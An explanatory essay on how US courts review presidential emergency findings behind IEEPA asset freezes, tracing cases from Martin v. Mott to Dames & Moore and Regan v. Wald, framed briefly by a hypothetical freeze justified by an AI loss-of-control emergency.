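# How courts review executive findings of emergency behind asset freezes and sanctions, and what that means for an AI loss-of-control freeze

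## Emergency freezes and the findings that unlock them

An emergency asset freeze is a government order that forbids anyone to move or deal in certain property, though the owner keeps legal title. In the United States, the peacetime power to issue one comes mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). A President can use that power only after making an emergency finding, a formal statement that there is a threat of the kind Congress described and that it amounts to a national emergency. Presidents have made such findings about hostage-takers, terrorists and foreign hackers.

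Loss of control over an AI system, in which the system acts outside human direction and its operators cannot promptly stop or correct it, could become another ground for an emergency freeze. If a President froze accounts by declaring that this had happened, and the claim was false or a cover for another aim, a judge's options would depend largely on which step of the freeze was under review. American courts examine some steps closely but barely examine others, including the finding of emergency that starts the process.

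### From declaration to frozen account

The process starts when the President declares a national emergency under the U.S. *National Emergencies Act* (1976) (NEA). The Act requires the President to send the proclamation to Congress immediately, publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and specify which statutory powers the administration will use. It does not define "emergency". The Brennan Center for Justice, a law institute at New York University, has catalogued 137 powers that become available after a declaration, including IEEPA.

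For sanctions, the declaration usually appears in an executive order that also invokes IEEPA. Executive Order 13920 of May 2020, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by President*, shows the usual form, although it restricted purchases of electrical equipment and did not freeze accounts. President Trump found that foreign adversaries were exploiting weaknesses in the American power grid and that unrestricted buying of foreign grid equipment made this easier. He therefore determined that the foreign supply was "an unusual and extraordinary threat" with its source substantially abroad. He named no country or incident in these findings, and the wording of the last one follows IEEPA almost exactly.

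A freeze order also describes the kinds of people whose property the government may block, and sometimes names a few of them in an annex. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, then decides who else fits the description. Each such decision is called a designation. For most freezes, a designation puts the person's name on the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, and everyone in the country must then block that person's property, as OFAC explains in its account of list-based sanctions. The freeze also covers companies in which blocked persons own half or more. No judge approves any of this in advance. An amendment to IEEPA that Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001 even lets the government block property while it is still investigating.

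Banks do the actual freezing. OFAC describes blocked property as frozen but "not seized", meaning that the owner keeps title but may not use, withdraw or transfer it without permission. A bank that blocks property must report it within 10 business days and attach the supporting documents, according to OFAC's *If I reject a transaction or block property*. OFAC lets the bank hold the money in separate accounts or pool it, provided it keeps an audit trail that allows it to release the right sum later with interest. Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter, a bank that violates a blocking order risks civil penalties, and criminal ones if it acts wilfully. Complying in good faith makes it immune from suit, so it has no reason to ask whether the emergency is real.

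The owner has two ways to get at the money without going to court. One is a licence, which is OFAC's permission for a particular payment or class of payments. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Blocked account; blocked property*, bars every payment and withdrawal from a blocked account without such permission, so a company that needs to pay its staff has to apply to the office that froze its account. The other is a petition for removal from the list. OFAC (2026) launched an online portal for these petitions at the end of June. Petitioners may argue that the listing had an insufficient basis or that the circumstances behind it have changed. They may also ask for a list of the unclassified sources that support the decision, which OFAC calls a courtesy document. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, notes that OFAC faces no fixed deadline. After a refusal the person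 can petition again, but OFAC expects new arguments or evidence and may otherwise refer them to its earlier answer. Neither route lets the owner dispute the emergency itself, because OFAC works under the President's order and cannot rule that the order rests on a falsehood.

The emergency ends when the President terminates it or lets a year pass without renewing it, or when Congress enacts a joint resolution ending it. The President can veto that resolution, so in practice Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to end an emergency the President wants to keep. The NEA also directs each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on termination. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, a guide to the procedure, reports that both chambers interpret this as allowing a vote if a member introduces a resolution, but not requiring one.

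Presidents can easily renew an emergency. By September 2024 they had extended the one declared on 14 September 2001 twenty-three times. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a study for Congress updated in September 2025, counted 77 emergencies declared under IEEPA, 46 of them still in effect. These emergencies often last nearly a decade, and the oldest, from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, is in its fifth decade. Until 2023 Congress had never tried to terminate an IEEPA emergency. Because Congress has been so passive, someone who thinks a finding is false has little choice but to sue.

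### What the President has to find

The conditions for a freeze stand in two sections of IEEPA, 1701 and 1702. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, in the government's copy of April 2026, has section 1701 in the same words as older printings. Taken together the two sections set these conditions:

- The country's security, economy or foreign policy faces an "unusual and extraordinary threat".
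- The threat has its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States".
- The President has declared a national emergency with respect to that threat. A new threat needs a new declaration.
- The President uses the powers to "deal with" the threat, and they "may not be exercised for any other purpose".
- The property is property in which a foreign country or a foreign national "has any interest".

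The last condition excludes purely domestic money, but "any interest" is broad, and even a small foreign stake in an account can be enough. Congress also exempted some things entirely, including personal communications that transfer nothing of value and the import or export of information such as books and films. The government can confiscate assets outright only when the United States is in armed hostilities or under foreign attack.

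It is less clear who decides whether a threat meets these conditions. Section 1701 makes the powers available "to deal with any unusual and extraordinary threat" if the President declares an emergency. A challenger can argue that the threat must actually exist, since otherwise there is nothing to deal with, and that the declaration is a separate requirement. The contrast with section 1702 supports this reading. Section 1701 doesn't refer to what the President "determines", but section 1702 lets him confiscate the property of those whom "he determines" to have joined an attack, and stop humanitarian donations where he "determines" that they would impair his response.

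The government answers that declaring an emergency is one way a President determines something, and that Congress asked for the reasons in reports to Congress, not in the declaration. Section 1703 of the U.S. Code requires the President to report to Congress immediately on why he "believes" the circumstances amount to such a threat and why he believes the measures are necessary, with follow-up reports every six months. It does not mention courts. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the ruling on the tariffs that President Trump imposed under IEEPA, the U.S. Supreme Court briefly summarized the conditions by saying that the President must "identify" a threat and declare an emergency, which is consistent with either side's position.

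### Five questions for a court

A judge can decide several questions about an emergency freeze separately, though people who say that a court "upheld the emergency" often treat them as one. In a hypothetical case, several undersea cables fail off New York. The President declares that foreign saboteurs are cutting them, and OFAC freezes the account of Marlin Survey, a small foreign-owned firm that maps the seabed. In fact, a New Jersey dredging crew tore the cables by accident. Marlin sues, and its lawyers can ask the judge to decide five questions.

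- Is there an emergency at all? The cables did fail, but the crew has gone home and nothing more is going to break.
- Is it the kind of emergency the statute describes? A dredging accident in American waters has no foreign source, however much damage it did.
- Does the measure fit the emergency? The judge might ask whether IEEPA permits this type of measure in the first place (the tariffs failed on that point) and then whether freezing a mapping firm's account does anything to protect cables.
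- Does the measure cover this person and this property? Marlin may say that it never worked near the cables, or that the money belongs to an American client.
- Is the stated reason the real one? Perhaps Marlin's owner had been paying for advertisements against the President.

The question about the real reason concerns pretext, a stated reason that is not the real reason for a decision. A finding can involve pretext or falsehood without the other. A President who sincerely believed a mistaken intelligence report about saboteurs would have made a false finding without any pretext. If saboteurs really had cut the cables and the President used the occasion to ruin a critic, he would be acting on a pretext even though every word of the declaration was true. The two also require different evidence. Engineers can show who broke a cable, but showing why a President signed an order takes memos, witnesses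 or a careless public statement. The ban on using IEEPA "for any other purpose" gives a challenger some statutory basis for a claim of pretext, but it is uncertain whether a judge will look beyond the order's stated reasons to apply it.

### How hard the court looks

For each question, the judge must also decide how far to accept the executive's judgment in place of the court's own. The levels of deference, called standards of review, range from no scrutiny to a fresh decision by the court, and Marlin's prospects change with each one.

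At the bottom is the political question doctrine, under which courts decline to decide an issue because it belongs to the elected branches. If the judge treats the existence of an emergency this way, Marlin loses on that issue even if it has a signed confession from the dredging crew, because the judge never considers whether saboteurs cut the cables.

Ultra vires (Latin for "beyond the powers") review gives Marlin a slightly better chance. The judge asks whether the President exceeded the powers the law grants, usually by comparing the order with the statute and accepting the facts stated in the order. Marlin would win if the order itself blamed the dredgers, since the President would then have admitted that the threat had no foreign source. It would also win if the order transferred the money to the Treasury, because IEEPA allows freezing but not confiscation in peacetime. It would probably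 lose if the order blamed foreign saboteurs in the correct statutory language.

Under rational-basis review, courts also consider the link between the measure and its aim, but the link need only be plausible. The freeze passes because Marlin sells maps of the seabed, which saboteurs could use. The government need not prove that anyone bought a map for sabotage, or that this risk was the President's actual reason for the freeze.

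In a 2025 brief against the tariffs, the Brennan Center for Justice conceded that courts rarely review whether an emergency exists, but argued that they should when a President has made an "obvious mistake". Under that standard, the crew's confession, once it was public and undisputed, might be enough to free Marlin's account, but a contested report by Marlin's own engineers would not. Because the proposal leaves most of the President's discretion alone, it is easier for a judge to accept, but it would not catch a false finding that had some evidence behind it.

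Arbitrary-and-capricious review is the ordinary test for American agencies. The agency must have explained its decision rationally, and the record before it must support the explanation. So OFAC would have to produce the file on Marlin. If the file held nothing but an invoice an analyst had misread, the judge would send the decision back or set it aside. But the judge does not retry the case, so OFAC can win with evidence that would not persuade a jury. The judge also ordinarily considers only the file as it stood on the day of the decision, which excludes the material Marlin has gathered since.

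Judges in Canada, the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe often also ask whether the measure is proportionate, meaning that it suits its aim and is no harsher than necessary. A judge applying this test might accept that the freeze was lawful in principle but still object to its scope. Stopping Marlin's map sales for a month would have protected the cables just as well as freezing its whole account, while letting the company pay its staff.

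The strictest standard is de novo review, in which the judge decides afresh without deferring to the executive. For Marlin, this would mean a hearing where engineers testify about the cables and the judge rules on who broke them. American judges mostly reserve this standard for the meaning of statutes, which they see as their job to decide, and seldom apply it to the facts of an emergency. A challenger therefore does much better arguing about what a word in IEEPA means than proving that the President got the facts wrong.

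### The President, the agency and the secret file

The standard of review depends partly on who made the decision. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which provides for arbitrary-and-capricious review, lets people sue over the final action of an "agency", a term that covers OFAC but not the President.

In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot review a President's decisions for abuse of discretion under the APA unless Congress expressly allows it. Massachusetts had sued under the APA after losing a seat in the House of Representatives when the Commerce Department assigned federal employees serving overseas to their home states in the 1990 census. The APA's definition of "agency" neither includes nor excludes the President, and the justices refused to read that silence as permission for review. The state could not challenge the Commerce Department's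 report either, because the President was free to change the figures and so the final decision was his. The justices left claims under the Constitution open.

Two years later, in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Court rejected an obvious workaround. Senator Arlen Specter and others had tried to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard by arguing that officials had broken the procedures in the base-closure law, and that the President had therefore acted unconstitutionally in approving their list. The Court replied that a President who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. It assumed for the sake of argument that courts can review some claims that a President exceeded a statute, but held that they may not review how the President uses discretion granted by Congress.

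In a freeze, the designation is easier to challenge than the emergency behind it. The APA does not cover the emergency declaration or the executive order, because those are the President's acts, but it does cover the designation, which is OFAC's. Marlin can make OFAC justify, document by document, why it belongs on a list of suspected saboteurs, but it has no comparable way to make anyone justify the claim that there are saboteurs. If an administration invented the emergency but documented its designations carefully, the designations might survive review. If the President himself names Marlin in the annex to the order, there may be no agency decision to challenge. Marlin can still ask a court to stop officials from carrying out an order that IEEPA does not permit, as businesses did with the tariffs, but it would then be arguing mostly about the words of the statute. If it wins under the APA,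 it gets its name off the list but no damages, as Chambers points out.

Even when a court reviews OFAC's file, the party whose assets are frozen may be unable to answer all the evidence in it. Under 50 U.S.C. § 1702(c), the government can submit classified evidence to the judge *ex parte* and *in camera*, which means privately and without the other side. Suppose the file on Marlin contains an intercepted message about "the survey boat", and the judge finds it damning. Marlin's lawyers could have explained that the boat belonged to another company, but they do not know that the message exists. The judge has to notice the weakness with help only from the government, which wants the freeze to stand.

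Congress specified that the subsection does not "confer or imply any right to judicial review", so a challenger cannot use it as a ground for suing. The subsection covers only determinations "made under this section", meaning section 1702, which contains the blocking power, while the finding of a threat is made under section 1701. On a literal reading, the government would therefore need some other legal basis for using evidence kept secret from the challenger to defend the emergency itself. The issue rarely comes up, because a judge who declines to examine the emergency has no need to see evidence for it.

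## 1827 to 1977: from conclusive findings to statutes meant to limit them

American judges were refusing to examine some emergency findings 150 years before Congress passed IEEPA. They examined others closely, and by the 1930s the Supreme Court had precedents for both approaches. A President who froze accounts on a false claim would rely on the precedents for deference, while the account holders would rely on those for close review.

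### Findings that bound the courts

In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the U.S. Supreme Court held that only the President could decide whether an emergency that allowed him to call out the militia had arisen, and that his decision bound everyone else. Jacob Mott, a private in the New York militia, had refused to go when the President called out part of it in the late summer of 1814, during the war with Britain. A court martial fined him $96, a deputy marshal named Martin took his goods to cover the fine, and Mott sued to get them back. One of his objections was that the government had never alleged an invasion or any other event that allows a President to call out the militia. The New York courts sided with him, but the Supreme Court reversed them.

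Justice Joseph Story gave mostly practical reasons. The enemy could succeed while soldiers weighed the evidence for an order. Officers who obeyed could face ruinous lawsuits if a jury later disagreed about the facts. The President's evidence might also be secret, or fall short of courtroom proof. Story conceded that a President could abuse the power, but thought elections and a watchful Congress would guard against it.

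Some of this reasoning applies poorly to a freeze, because a bank can block an account today and a court can hear the dispute next month without any military harm. The point about secret evidence, however, applies as well to foreign hackers as to British troops. Story's way of reading the statute is a bigger problem for challengers. He held that when a law lets a person act on his own opinion of certain facts, that person is the sole judge of them. He applied this rule to a 1795 militia law that operated "whenever the United States shall be invaded" or in imminent danger of it, even though the law mentioned the President's judgment only in deciding how many men to call. Under that approach, it would not help Marlin Survey, the mapping firm in the earlier example, to point out that section 1701 of IEEPA does not refer to what the President "determines". Still, nobody in the case doubted that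 there had been a war, so the Court never faced a finding that looked false.

The finding in *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948) looked much more doubtful. The Alien Enemy Act of 1798 lets the President detain and remove citizens of a hostile nation during a "declared war". Kurt Ludecke was a former Nazi who had fallen out with the party and escaped from a German concentration camp. The government interned him in 1942, and in January 1946, eight months after Germany surrendered, the Attorney General ordered his removal as a dangerous alien. Ludecke denied that he was dangerous and that the war was still going on. Another 530 people under similar orders were waiting for the result.

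He lost by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that courts could check whether Congress had declared war and whether the person really was an enemy alien, but could not review the finding of danger. He added that the President had proclaimed that the war was still going on, and that ending it was a political act. The Brennan Center for Justice takes the case to mean that the end of a war is too political for judges to decide. The opinion does not go quite that far, because Frankfurter declined to say whether a court could ever find that a war that continued only on paper had ended. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, called the continuing war "a pure fiction". Germany had no army or central government left, and the Allies were running the country.

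Even the limited check that Frankfurter allowed would do little in a freeze case. A judge can confirm a declared war by looking up the Act of Congress that declared it, but an emergency under IEEPA begins with the President's own declaration. Looking that up shows only that he declared an emergency, not that one exists.

### Findings that courts tested

The owners of the Chastleton, an apartment house in Washington, had more success challenging a law that rested on an old emergency. Congress had begun regulating rents in the capital in 1919, after the First World War filled the city with government workers. In May 1922 it declared that the housing emergency still existed and renewed the law for two years. That August the city's Rent Commission cut the Chastleton's rents. The owners said the emergency was over by then and the law could no longer justify interfering with their property.

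In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that this was a question for a court. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that judges owe respect to a legislature's statement about present facts, but wrote that a court is "not at liberty to shut its eyes to an obvious mistake". The Brennan Center took its proposed standard for the tariff cases from this passage. A law that depends on an emergency can also lapse when the emergency ends. Holmes noted that the government needed fewer workers and that there had been a lot of construction, and said that if the only question were whether the law still operated in 1924, the Court would have to say it did not. But the owners' case depended on conditions in 1922, so the Court sent it back for the trial court to take evidence.

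The case closest to a false finding came from the Texas oil fields. In August 1931 Governor Ross Sterling declared martial law in several counties, claiming that operators who flouted the state's conservation laws had brought on "insurrection, tumult, riot". His troops shut the wells. Production resumed under limits set by the Railroad Commission, the state's oil regulator. Some operators then sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the limits. The governor responded by imposing the same limit of 165 barrels per well per day by military order, and later lowered it to 100.

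A panel of three federal judges heard evidence and found that there had been no insurrection, that the civil courts had stayed open, and that nobody had used dynamite or threatened any particular property in the field. The governor and his general testified that they had believed reports of a coming riot, but the judges found "no warrant in the evidence for such belief". They ordered the governor to stop restricting the wells, and in *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that order.

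Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes cited *Martin v. Mott* rather than overruling it, and said that a governor's decision to call out troops is conclusive. But he said courts can review what the troops then do to private property. The governor has a range of honest judgment, but his measures must be in good faith and directly related to stopping the disorder. To apply that test in Texas, the judges had to ask whether there was any disorder to stop. So although the Supreme Court left the governor's finding formally intact, it considered many of the same facts when it reviewed the measure.

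The operators claimed that the state's real aim was to prop up the price of oil, which the governor denied. Time's *Business* pages reported that his action and a similar one in Oklahoma had raised the price of crude from 10 cents a barrel to more than a dollar. The Supreme Court did not need to decide his motive because the evidence had failed to show the facts he relied on. Someone challenging a suspected pretext may therefore be able to win by disproving the declared facts, without proving what an official was thinking.

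Two years later, in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), the Court looked at the facts and sided with the government. Minnesota had let courts delay foreclosures during the Depression. A lender had bought the Blaisdells' property at a foreclosure sale for $3,700, against a market value of about $6,000, and a state court gave the couple two more years to buy it back if they paid $40 a month in the meantime. The lender argued that the Constitution forbids states to rewrite contracts this way, even in an emergency. The justices held, five to four, that an emergency existed and justified the delay. They relied on the findings of Minnesota's legislature and courts, which they checked against common knowledge of the Depression, and they gave weight to the relief being temporary and conditional. Hughes also wrote that "Emergency does not create power", though it may be the occasion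 for using an existing power.

Congress made the first of these three findings, a governor the second and a state legislature the third, so none came from a President. All three concerned events at home, and the cases depended on constitutional protections for property or contracts that the judges could not apply without knowing the facts. An IEEPA freeze also restricts property, but a President orders it to deal with a foreign threat, so it looks more like *Ludecke*. The government would add that *Sterling* involved a federal court correcting a state official, which raises no question about the balance of power between judges and the President.

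### The bank closure of 1933

On 6 March 1933, two days after taking office, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States. Frightened depositors had been withdrawing cash and gold. His first order ran for four days, but he extended it, and banks began to reopen on 13 March. He relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 (TWEA), which Congress had passed to let Presidents take economic measures against enemy nations in wartime, such as blocking their property. The country was not at war, and the people who lost access to their money were mostly Americans.

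On 9 March 1933, Congress amended TWEA to cover national emergencies as well as wars, and approved what Roosevelt had already done. According to a 1977 House report quoted by the Brennan Center, Congress understood that it was granting unusual powers that Presidents should not normally have in peacetime. But it set no expiry date for the amendment.

The bank runs were real, so a judge who asked only whether there was an emergency would have found nothing wrong. But the statute Roosevelt relied on was meant for a different kind of emergency, and Congress removed that objection before a lawsuit could get far. A President whose party controls Congress may be able to get it to remove the legal objection to a freeze that a court is about to strike down.

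### Youngstown and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running through a threatened strike. He said the army could not do without the steel. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected a power of that kind five years earlier. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Black, writing for the Court, held that the President needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. He did not dispute that a stoppage would hurt the war effort.

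Later courts have relied more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done:

- If Congress has authorized the action, the President's power is at its greatest, because he has his own authority and everything Congress can delegate.
- If Congress has been silent, he can rely only on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the two branches may share authority and events often decide the outcome.
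- If Congress has forbidden the action, expressly or by implication, his power is at its "lowest ebb". Jackson put the steel seizure here.

A freeze under IEEPA seems to belong in Jackson's first category, but only if the statute's conditions are met. Suppose a President blocks accounts over a foreign threat that does not exist. His lawyers will say that Congress authorized the freeze, and a challenger will say that Congress authorized freezes only for real threats and impliedly prohibited the rest. Jackson's categories do not settle this dispute, which depends on whether a court may examine the basis for the President's finding.

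Jackson also thought the framers had a good reason for giving the President no general emergency power. They suspected, he wrote, that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". His main example was Germany's Weimar Republic, whose constitution let the president suspend basic rights in an emergency. Its governments did so more than 250 times in 13 years. He concluded that such powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them. He meant mainly legislatures, and he doubted that courts could keep power in the hands of a Congress that did not use it.

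### The 1971 import surcharge

In August 1971, President Richard Nixon declared an emergency over the country's balance of payments and put a temporary 10 per cent surcharge on most dutiable imports. His proclamation did not mention TWEA, but the government's lawyers invoked it later, when Yoshida International, an importer of Japanese zippers, sued for a refund.

The Customs Court ruled for Yoshida, but the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals reversed that ruling in *United States v. Yoshida International* (1975). The appeals court said that courts will not "normally" review the essentially political questions of whether an emergency exists or continues. The Brennan Center relies heavily on the word "normally", which it reads as leaving room for review in an abnormal case. The court did not say what such a case would look like, and it had no need to, since Yoshida's refund did not depend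 on disproving the payments crisis.

It was readier to review what the President did in response. The measure had to bear a reasonable relation both to the power Congress had delegated and to the emergency. The surcharge passed because it was temporary, stayed within rates that Congress had set, and acted on imports, which were part of the payments problem. The judges warned that declaring an emergency would not let a President set whatever tariffs he liked. A freeze could fail the same test if it had nothing to do with the declared threat. But a President who invents a threat can describe it to match the accounts he wants to freeze, and a court that takes his description as given will find a reasonable relation. (*Yoshida* itself became a contested precedent in the tariff cases of 2025 and 2026.)

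### What Congress tried to change

Meanwhile a Senate special committee found four emergencies still in force: Roosevelt's from 1933, Truman's from the Korean War, one that Nixon had declared over a postal strike in 1970, and the one behind the surcharge. Together they kept in effect more than 470 provisions of law that let a President seize property, control transport and communications, and impose martial law. No general statute yet governed how emergencies began or ended.

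The committee responded with the NEA, which required Presidents to declare emergencies openly and renew them every year. It also let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not need the President's signature. This power was meant to be the main safeguard, but in 1983 the Supreme Court held such resolutions unconstitutional, and in 1985 Congress replaced them with joint resolutions, which a President can veto.

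An early draft of the NEA allowed a President to declare an emergency when he found it "essential" to the defence, safety or well-being of the country. The Senate Committee on Government Operations deleted that passage. In the 2025 tariff litigation, the government cited statements by the special committee's co-chairs to argue that Congress had left "emergency" undefined to avoid constraining the President. The Brennan Center replied by citing the Government Operations Committee's report, which gives nearly the opposite reason. The committee feared that the wording was too broad and might itself give Presidents new power, and it preferred to leave the criteria to the individual statutes that grant emergency powers. The report is better evidence of why the committee deleted the passage. But the committee's plan failed in practice because most of those statutes require only a declaration.

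IEEPA is one of the exceptions. Congress had left TWEA out of the NEA while it studied how Presidents were using the Act, and the 1977 House report concluded that TWEA had become "essentially an unlimited grant of authority" at home and abroad. Congress then confined TWEA to declared wars and wrote IEEPA for peacetime, with a narrower list of powers and the requirement of an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. According to the report, emergencies are "rare and brief" and different from "normal, ongoing problems". This distinction helps a challenger who argues that a President has relabelled an old problem as an emergency, but it helps less when the emergency is invented, because a made-up attack can sound as sudden and rare as a real one.

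Neither statute defines "emergency" or tells a judge how closely to examine the President's finding. When the Senate committee urged passage of the NEA, it promised "safeguards providing for Congressional review" and did not mention the courts. A challenger can fairly say that Congress wanted IEEPA's limits to constrain the President, but there is much less evidence that Congress expected judges to enforce them by deciding whether a threat was real.

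## 1979 to 1987: Dames &amp; Moore, Regan v. Wald and the unexamined emergency

President Jimmy Carter was the first to use IEEPA, in November 1979, and the emergency he declared was plainly real. On 4 November several hundred demonstrators overran the American embassy in Tehran and took 63 Americans hostage, and Iran's new government did not intervene. The lawsuits over Carter's response gave the Supreme Court its first chance to interpret IEEPA, in Dames & Moore v. Regan. Nobody disputed the emergency, so the justices did not have to decide whether a court may review an emergency finding. People who think no court can do so often rely on that ruling and on two others from the 1980s, one about Cuba and one about Nicaragua.

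### The Iran freeze

Carter signed the freeze order at 8 a.m. on 14 November, after lawyers had spent several days drafting it. According to a press account repeated in the Justice Department's legal history of the crisis, a Treasury official read before dawn that Iran was about to withdraw its money from American banks, and the Treasury Secretary woke the President to recommend that he sign. The hostage-taking was the reason for the emergency, but the threatened withdrawal determined when Carter signed. A President facing a real emergency may have several reasons to act, so a second reason does not prove that the first is a pretext.

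The order froze nearly $6 billion belonging to Iran's government, its agencies and its central bank, including dollar deposits at foreign branches of American banks. It did not cover property that belonged entirely to private Iranians. Iran announced the next day that it had nationalized all American assets in the country.

The American firm Dames & Moore was one of many companies with claims against Iran. It had studied sites for an Iranian nuclear power plant until Iran's Atomic Energy Organization ended the contract in June 1979, and it wanted about $3.4 million for work already done. It sued in California that December and obtained attachments against the property of several Iranian banks. An attachment is a court order that holds a defendant's property as security in case the plaintiff wins. The firm needed the Treasury's permission because OFAC's rules voided any unlicensed attachment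 of Iranian property. The Treasury had licensed attachments of this kind but had kept the right to revoke the licence at any time.

On 19 January 1981, with Algeria as intermediary, the two governments agreed to the Algiers Accords. Iran released the last 52 hostages the next day. The United States promised to cancel the attachments, end the lawsuits in its courts and send the claims to a new arbitration tribunal. It also had to arrange the transfer of Iranian assets in American banks out of the country by 19 July, with $1 billion going into an account at the Bank of England to pay the tribunal's awards. Carter ordered the banks to hand over the assets, and in February President Ronald Reagan suspended the claims.

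Dames & Moore won its case against Iran anyway, and it arranged for a sheriff in Washington State to auction some Iranian property. In April 1981 it also sued Treasury Secretary Donald Regan to block the orders that carried out the settlement. A month later the trial court dismissed that suit, stopped the firm from collecting what Iran owed it and cancelled its attachments.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) reached the U.S. Supreme Court within two months. The justices took the case before the appeals court had ruled, because Iran could accuse the United States of breaking the agreement if the money had not moved by 19 July. Their scheduling order gave the lawyers until 19 June to file opening briefs and set the argument for 24 June. Justice William Rehnquist dissented from that order but wrote the Court's opinion, which came out on 2 July.

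### What Dames & Moore decided

The U.S. Supreme Court held that IEEPA authorized the President to cancel the attachments and move the money. The statute lets him "nullify" rights in foreign property and "compel" its "transfer". Dames & Moore argued that once a President has frozen property, he can only keep it frozen or release it, but Rehnquist rejected that reading because it would ignore those verbs. He wrote that frozen assets give the President a "bargaining chip" against a hostile country, and that private creditors could deprive him of it if their attachments survived. The government did not owe the firm compensation for the attachments, because the firm had held them under a licence that the Treasury could revoke.

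A freeze can therefore do more than hold money in place. The Dames & Moore opinion acknowledged that IEEPA does not let a President take title to foreign assets, yet it allowed him to dispose of these assets permanently. But Iran had agreed to the arrangement and the objection came from a creditor, so the ruling gives weaker support to a President who wants to give away frozen money over its owner's objection.

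Suspending the lawsuits was harder to justify. The Court found that IEEPA did not authorize it, because a lawsuit over a debt determines whether the defendant owes money and is not a transaction in any particular property. The government also relied on the Hostage Act of 1868, which requires the President to use means short of war to free wrongly imprisoned citizens. Congress had passed that act because some countries were refusing to recognize the citizenship of naturalized Americans, and the Court did not treat it as specific permission either.

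The Court upheld the suspension anyway because it found that Congress had acquiesced in it. Presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments by agreement, at least ten times since 1952. Congress had set up a commission to distribute the proceeds of such settlements and had not objected to this one. *President's Foreign Economic Powers After Dames & Moore v. Regan* (Marks and Grabow, 1982) is subtitled "Legislation by Acquiescence". The Court also gave weight to the claimants' access to the new tribunal. It left open whether the suspension might entitle the firm to compensation.

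The Court relied on the practice of settling claims, which Congress had repeatedly supported with legislation. Congress has passed nothing comparable to help Presidents make findings without evidence. This difference weakens an argument that a government defending a doubtful emergency might make: that Congress has watched Presidents declare dozens of emergencies without judicial review, and so has accepted that courts should stay out.

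Rehnquist dealt with the emergency in a footnote, where he quoted the statute and noted that the firm "does not challenge President Carter's declaration of a national emergency". The hostages had been home for more than five months by then, so the firm might have argued that the emergency was over, but the opinion records no such argument. The owners of the Chastleton had made that argument about Washington's housing shortage.

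Government lawyers are most likely to quote the passage in which Rehnquist repeated Justice Jackson's statement from *Youngstown* that an action authorized by Congress enjoys "the strongest of presumptions", with a heavy burden on anyone who attacks it. But IEEPA authorizes action only to deal with a foreign threat, and in 1981 both sides accepted that there was one. If a challenger denies that the threat exists, the dispute is about whether Congress authorized the freeze, and a court cannot apply the presumption without assuming that it did.

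The Court also warned in unusually direct terms against reading the opinion broadly. It wrote that it was trying to "lay down no general 'guidelines' covering other situations not involved here" and stressed at the end that it was not recognizing an unlimited power to settle claims. The Court again treated the decision as narrow in the 2026 tariff case.

### Cuba, and a finding the law did not require

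Three years later, a group of Americans who wanted to travel to Cuba did argue to the Supreme Court that there was no emergency, but the law that stopped them did not require the President to declare a new emergency.

The reason was a compromise Congress had made in 1977. When it confined TWEA to wartime, the embargoes on Cuba, Vietnam and other countries still depended on the old peacetime emergencies. Declaring new emergencies to keep the embargoes might revive tensions that were easing, but letting them lapse would lose the United States bargaining power. The House committee also feared that a fight over Cuba and Vietnam would delay the whole bill. So Congress added a grandfather clause, a provision that exempts existing arrangements from a new law. It let a President continue using the TWEA "authorities" that were "being exercised" towards a country on 1 July 1977, as long as he found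 each year that this was in the national interest.

On that date Americans could generally pay for travel in Cuba under a licence the Treasury had issued a few months earlier. In 1982 the Reagan administration narrowed the licence. It still covered officials, journalists, professional researchers and people visiting close relatives, but no longer tourists or most business travellers. The administration said it wanted to reduce Cuba's earnings of hard currency, such as dollars, which Cuba could spend abroad.

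The travellers argued that Congress had preserved only the restrictions in force on 1 July 1977, when tourist spending was not banned. The Justice Department replied in its brief that Congress had a long tradition of letting Presidents adjust such controls as foreign policy changed. In *Regan v. Wald* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four for the government. Rehnquist, again writing for the majority, pointed out that Congress had preserved "authorities" and not "restrictions". He reasoned that the President used his authority over travel when he licensed it, so he could narrow the licence later.

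That settled the statutory question, but the travellers also claimed that the limits violated their constitutional freedom to travel. They argued that there was no emergency to justify the limits, because relations with Cuba involved only the "normal" tensions of international affairs. Rehnquist responded by quoting a 1952 deportation case, in which the Court had called foreign relations "largely immune from judicial inquiry or interference".

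Rehnquist did cite some evidence. State Department officials had written that Cuba was supporting armed violence in the Western Hemisphere and kept close to 40,000 troops in Africa and the Middle East. The majority found this an "adequate basis" for limiting travel. Rehnquist gave no figure for what American tourists spent in Cuba and did not ask whether any of it had paid for soldiers or weapons. The government had to show only that Cuba could plausibly use the currency that way, and its own officials' statements were sufficient evidence.

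Although that review was thin, the majority did not declare the subject unreviewable. If it had considered the state of relations with Cuba a political question, it would have had no reason to discuss the officials' statements. Because of the grandfather clause, the majority was also not deciding whether a President had met IEEPA's conditions, and no President had made the finding that IEEPA requires.

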